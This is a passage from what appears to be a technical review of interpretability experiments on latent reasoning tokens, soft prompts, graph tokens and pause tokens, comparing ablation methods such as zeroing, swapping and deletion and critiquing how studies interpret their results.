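Using zeros may also exaggerate an intervention's effects. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to play chess with latent tokens and measured how often its moves were legal. Replacing the latent tokens with a fixed vector, or with noise of similar size, made no clear difference, and removing them did slight harm. Replacing them with exact zeros cut the share of legal moves from 48% to 1% before reinforcement learning and from 61% to 9% after it. Some of the changed answers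 in the step-by-step study may therefore result from the zeros. The zeros are less likely to explain why arithmetic was more sensitive than everyday knowledge, because both tasks received the same treatment.

### Where the studies really disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different tasks. Aswal and colleagues, Cui and colleagues, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe all found that ordinary Coconut and CODI need their latent tokens for arithmetic but hardly need them for logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues ran their swaps only on general knowledge, so their results don't contradict the arithmetic findings. The visual studies used questions that the model could usually answer from the image itself, and when Viveiros and colleagues prevented this, the model did depend on its latent tokens.

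Most of the evidence that models use latent tokens comes from GPT-2 small and models with about 1 billion parameters, while the text models with clear null results from changing the tokens' content had 7 to 14 billion. Stronger models may need latent tokens less because they can answer more questions directly. But the larger models were also tested on different tasks, so the existing results can't show how much of the difference is due to size.

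Researchers disagree about how to interpret small effects. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed all the latent tokens, which changed 10.7% of answers, and concluded that the early latent tokens are critical to the outcome. Zhang and colleagues changed between 7.8% and 23.1% of answers with their swaps and concluded that latent tokens have very little influence. The interventions differ, but the two groups described effects of similar size in nearly opposite ways.

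Chang and colleagues also transplanted latent tokens between problems. This changed 2.5% of answers, whereas transplanting written traces changed 95%. They still interpret the latent-token result as the transfer of a reasoning plan, because 48.3% of those transplants moved the model towards the other problem's answer. But about half would be expected to do so if their effects were random.

The researchers' better evidence comes from small edits designed to make the correct answer more likely, which changed 21.5% and 24.1% of answers. This shows that latent tokens can affect the model's answers, but not that unedited latent tokens carry a plan, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction of the edit.

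The other real disagreement is about what it means when a model still answers correctly after its latent tokens are removed. Cui and colleagues think the model uses a shortcut around the tokens. Aswal and colleagues reply that the tokens may influence the answer even if another circuit can replace them. Both explanations predict the same accuracy after removal, so more removal experiments won't decide between them. The twin test is more useful because it leaves the latent tokens in place and gives them a specific wrong answer to pass on. A fair comparison between tasks would require training the same model on both. Aswal and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so they suggest this as a next step.

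## Soft prompts and other fixed tokens

Some tokens in a model's input are the same for every question, so they contain no information about the particular question being asked. The model may still answer badly without them. Soft prompts are the clearest case, because training makes them useful even though they don't change from question to question.

### How prompt tuning works

In the prompt tuning of Lester and colleagues, the model's weights θ stay fixed, and training looks for the prompt P that, placed before the embedded question X, makes the correct answers Y most probable:

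P* = the value of P that maximises Σ log Pr_θ(Y | [P; X])

With an 11-billion-parameter version of the model T5, this worked as well as training all the weights, and even a single learned vector gave strong results. Most smaller models needed more than one vector, but using more than 20 improved results only marginally.

The same frozen model can classify film reviews with one soft prompt and news articles with another, so a soft prompt carries information about the task but none about the particular question.

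### A null result known in advance

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much of a question's effect on the answer passes through the soft prompt, and copies the prompt from a run on question x′ into a run on question x. Let Y(x, P) be the output on question x with prompt P. The indirect effect is

Y(x, P(x′)) − Y(x, P(x)) = 0

because P(x′) and P(x) are the same vectors. Mean ablation across questions also replaces the prompt with itself. The result is zero whether the prompt is useless or essential, so the experiment provides no evidence either way. Swapping prompts between tasks is a real test, because the two prompts differ.

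The guarantee covers only the input vectors. In a GPT-style model, where tokens can't attend to later ones, the hidden states of a prompt placed before the question are also the same for every question, at every layer. But in T5's encoder, every token can attend to every other, so the hidden states at the prompt's positions can contain information about the question, and swapping them between questions could change the answer. The same is true of fixed tokens placed after the question in any transformer.

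### Presence, value and variation

Researchers need to ask separately whether a token's presence matters, whether its exact value matters, and whether its value varies with the input in a way that matters.

Suppose a model has to answer yes or no. Let x be 1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no, let t be the value of an added token, and let s be the logit difference between "yes" and "no". Here are four possibilities:

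- *Idle:* s = x, whatever happens to the token.
- *Only presence matters:* s = x if the token is there, and 0 if it isn't.
- *Soft prompt:* s = x·t, and t is always 1.
- *Carries the answer:* s = t, and t = x.

The table gives s for a question with x = 1. The swap replaces that question's token with the token from a question with x = −1, and deletion counts as t = 0.

| Token | Normal | Swapped | Set to 0.5 | Deleted |
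|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only presence matters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft prompt | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Carries the answer | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The swap tests variation, the new constant tests value, and deletion tests presence. A researcher who only swaps tokens can't tell a soft prompt from an idle token, and one who only deletes them can't tell a soft prompt from a token that carries the answer. The measure matters too, since setting the soft prompt to 0.5 halves s on every question but leaves accuracy at 100%. (The soft prompt here is the placeholder network from earlier with different letters.)

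### Removing parts of a soft prompt

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, trained soft prompts for a small T5 model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The best prompt scored 62%, compared with 38% for the model without a prompt. Adding the prompt clearly changed the model's answers, but it may not have helped the model read the passages. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are yes, so a model would get these scores by always answering yes with the prompt and always answering no without it.

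Other researchers have removed only part of a prompt. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *XPrompt*, started with 20 trained vectors for a T5 model with 3 billion parameters and divided each vector into 16 pieces. They multiplied every vector and piece by a mask γ, normally 1, and scored its importance as

I = average of |∂L/∂γ|

where L is the loss. They set the masks of low-scoring parts to 0 and trained the rest again. The pruned prompts kept between 1.25% and 71.25% of the original numbers, depending on the task, and scored higher than the full prompts on all seven tasks. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 89.2% to 92.8% with only 512 of the 40,960 numbers left.

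Ma and colleagues conclude that some prompt tokens harm performance. The importance score can't show this because taking the absolute value discards the sign. A very harmful token would therefore get a high score. Better evidence comes from a control in which they kept only the low-scoring parts. After retraining, these did worse than randomly chosen parts.

The retraining makes it hard to tell whether the original prompt used the parts that were removed. On RTE, retraining could have changed the remaining 512 numbers to do what the removed ones had done, so the result shows only that a much smaller prompt is sufficient. The gains may also be slightly too high, because Ma and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using the validation sets on which they report results. On the smallest task, the gain of 1.8 points amounts to one question.

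More recent results suggest that parts of a prompt can worsen a model's answers to some questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, compared ordinary soft prompts with an earlier method, DPC, that masks prompt information when it seems to interfere with the model's reasoning. DPC was more accurate in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, by 3.3 to 5.8 points. If masking a token improves the answers, the token was having an effect, so it isn't spare.

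Huang and colleagues also describe prompts as losing "redundant" structure during training. They count loops in the geometric arrangement of the prompt's vectors and find that prompts with fewer loops tend to be more accurate (a rank correlation of −0.32). But both quantities change during training, which could explain the correlation. The researchers also did not remove a vector to see whether another could replace it, so the loop count does not measure redundancy in the sense used here.

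### What tolerance of changes means

A prompt may still work after it is changed because some of its tokens are unnecessary, because many different prompts solve the task equally well, or because small changes to the prompt have little effect on the model's response. These explanations lead to different predictions.

Suppose a prompt consists of one number t, and the model does the task if t is between 0.8 and 1.2 or between −1.2 and −0.8. There are many equivalent solutions, and training might end at 1 or at −1. The prompt is also stable, since moving it from 1 to 1.1 does no harm. But it isn't spare, because setting it to 0 makes the model fail. Averaging 1 and −1 also gives 0. A researcher who saw only that both solutions worked might wrongly conclude that any value would do.

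To show that tokens are unnecessary, a researcher has to delete them from a finished prompt without retraining, and delete them together in case they compensate for one another. To test stability, the researcher has to add noise of increasing size to a finished prompt. Noise added during training is less informative, because the prompt may learn to tolerate it. *Robust Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models with Mild Semantic Noise* (2025), for example, describes a method that disturbs the prompt tokens in training and penalises the resulting changes in the logits.

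The evidence for many equivalent solutions is much stronger. It comes from attempts to read soft prompts by finding the word whose embedding is closest to each vector. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained prompts for GPT-2 to minimise

task loss + 0.01 × distance from the embedding of a chosen text

where the distance is the squared distance per token. They used five classification tasks and 62 texts that had nothing to do with them. On average across tasks, the closest words matched at least 94% of the chosen text, while accuracy was less than 2% below that of an unrestricted prompt of the same length.

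One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, though it read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. A prompt for rating film reviews read as a line of computer code. Prompts close to a true description of their task did no better than prompts close to irrelevant text. The loss of accuracy shrank with model size, from 1.2% in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

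This is possible because infinitely many vectors have the same closest word. Suppose the vocabulary has two words with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the closest word is the one with the larger dot product. Then the first word is closest to both (3, 1) and (3, 2). If the model's behaviour depends on the second coordinate, the two prompts may make it do different tasks.

Soft prompts whose closest words are very different can perform equally well. Khashabi and colleagues trained each prompt separately, so this doesn't show that the model is insensitive to the prompt's value. Patel and colleagues write that replacing a soft prompt's vectors with the embeddings of their closest words removes the whole performance gain. Two prompts can therefore share the same readable text even though only one does the task.

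A wayward soft prompt can also contain readable information about the task that looking up the closest words doesn't reveal. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a language model to turn soft prompts into written descriptions. On new classification tasks, the descriptions included 80% of the correct category names on average. When used as ordinary prompts on a wider range of tasks, the descriptions kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance.

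### A graph token that became a soft prompt

A token that is supposed to vary with the input can also end up nearly constant. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) found this in G-Retriever, a system that answers questions about graphs (networks of connected facts or objects). G-Retriever gives a frozen Llama 2 7B the graph both as a written list of its nodes and connections and as a single token that a separate network computes from the graph.

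The graph tokens for different inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.985 or more in every configuration. The part of each token specific to its input was 4% to 12% as long as the part that all inputs shared. Di Francesco and colleagues replaced the token in the finished system. They also trained a version that used a learned constant, with no graph input. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks.

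| Token | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 85.6 | 81.4 | 70.3 |
| Mean over training examples | 85.4 | 81.0 | 68.5 |
| From another example | 84.3 | 80.2 | 69.4 |
| Learned constant, trained separately | 85.6 | 81.4 | 71.3 |

Setting the token to zero lowered the score by 60 to 82 points, so the model depends on the token. It does not clearly depend on how the token differs from graph to graph, though a small effect remains possible. Di Francesco and colleagues counted only differences above 2 points, because rerunning the same weights on WebQSP changed the score by 1.04 points. Using the mean token lowered the WebQSP score by 1.8 points, just below that threshold.

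They also tested whether the written list was masking the token's contribution. Removing the list lowered scores by 19 to 51 points. If the token had been a backup for the list, also replacing the token with its mean should have lowered scores much further, but it changed them by at most 1.04 points. Redundancy is therefore an unlikely explanation.

The shared part of the token seems to help the model perform the task. When Di Francesco and colleagues changed the training so that the tokens varied more, with an average similarity of 0.32, accuracy on ExplaGraphs fell from 85.6% to 57.8%. They suggest that information about each input was competing with the prompting function for the same token, so their improved system uses a separate token for the prompt.

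The size of the drop under zeroing is harder to interpret. Accuracy on ExplaGraphs falls by 82 points to below 4%. The task has only two answers, so the model must mostly have stopped giving valid ones. The token may normally determine the form of the answer, or a zero vector may disrupt the model in some other way. Deleting the token's position would help to distinguish these explanations, since in a visual model, replacing latent tokens with zeros did damage but skipping them did not.

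### Pause tokens

A *pause token* is a token with no content that gives the model more positions to compute with before it answers. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to use them. They inserted copies of one learned token at random places in the pretraining text, then put 10 or 50 copies after each question during fine-tuning.

On SQuAD, where the model has to find answers in a passage, using pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 36.4% to 55.9%. Using them only in fine-tuning gave 40.2%. Using them only in pretraining gave 38.4%, so most of the gain required pauses when the model was answering. Gains were smaller on most other tasks. On arithmetic, for example, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%.

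Models fine-tuned with 10 pause tokens still worked well with 5 to 25, but performance dropped drastically with none. The drop exaggerates what pauses contribute, because removing them puts a model that has always had them in an unfamiliar situation. The fairer comparison is with the model that had pauses only in pretraining.

Pauses could help in at least three ways. First, they could provide extra computation, since each pause has its own hidden state in every layer, and those states can combine information from the question. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that adding pauses lets some transformers of limited depth compute functions they otherwise couldn't. In its experiments, two-layer transformers with pauses learned to tell whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones, but those without pauses apparently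 couldn't.

Pauses could also change where the model attends, which is why *Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension* (2025) puts them after each paragraph of a long text. Or they could signal the format of what should follow, such as a short answer.

As a control, a researcher can keep the pause tokens but replace their hidden states with those from another question. This resample ablation can have an effect, whereas resampling the input vectors cannot, because they are the same for every question. If the pauses hold results computed from the question, the gain should disappear and the answer may move towards that of the other question. If the pauses only signal a format or absorb attention, the other question's states should work about as well. To tell whether the pauses signal a format or absorb attention, the researcher could replace them with a written instruction about the format,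 which should give the same gain only if the pauses helped by signalling the format.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, ran this kind of swap on large models with no special training in pauses. Adding dots or counting sequences after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. Earlier studies, including those by Lanham and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues, had found that dots didn't help ordinary models.

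The swap used 500 pairs of addition questions that shared the number to be added but asked about different facts. It copied the stored attention keys and values at 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's. The dots themselves were identical in both runs. After the swap, the first question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's possible outputs, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the swap changed 35% of answers but produced the other question's answer in only 6% of cases, so many of the changes were general damage.

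The dots' hidden states must carry information specific to the question, because general damage wouldn't make one particular wrong answer so much more likely. In a related task with two facts to add, swapping the hidden states only at positions where one of the facts could be decoded produced most of the effect, while swapping them at the other positions produced almost none.

The dots didn't help when they came before the question, where their hidden states can't depend on it, and this supports the same conclusion. The control is clean in these models. It is less clean in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, because tokens in the question could attend in both directions, so the hidden states of earlier pauses could depend on the question. In that experiment, pauses before the question still raised accuracy on SQuAD to 44.0%.

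Adding dots also shifts attention away from the question. In one layer of DeepSeek V3, the answer position gave the question up to 15.8% of its attention without dots but only 3% to 4% with them, and most of the difference went to the dots. This shift is compatible with extra computation, because attending to the dots would help the model if they held useful results.

### Whether collapsed latent tokens are soft prompts

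Li, Chen and colleagues concluded that nearly constant visual latent tokens behave like soft prompts or placeholders. Their main evidence is that replacing the tokens with a fixed vector barely changes performance. This shows that the model doesn't need the tokens to vary, which would also be true if it didn't use them at all.

A soft prompt should make the model perform better than it does without one. In the visual models that Viveiros and colleagues tested, skipping the latent tokens lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points and sometimes raised it. This suggests that the tokens were unnecessary on those questions rather than useful as prompts. Replacing the tokens with zeros severely hurt performance in one version of Monet, so its tokens aren't idle if zeros count as a valid test, but that doesn't show that the original tokens help the model.

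The case for calling G-Retriever's graph token a soft prompt is much stronger, because a learned constant matched the full system and the model lost accuracy when training made the token less constant. Getting similar evidence for visual latent tokens would first require a task on which skipping them lowers performance. If a fixed vector then restored performance, the tokens would need to be present but not to vary. The next test would be to use random vectors of the same size. If they worked equally well, the tokens would be placeholders whose values don't matter, but if only particular vectors worked, the tokens would be acting as a soft prompt.

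Researchers should also train one model with learned constants in place of the latent tokens and another with no latent block. Otherwise, a drop in performance after skipping the latent tokens might only mean that the model was never trained to answer without them.
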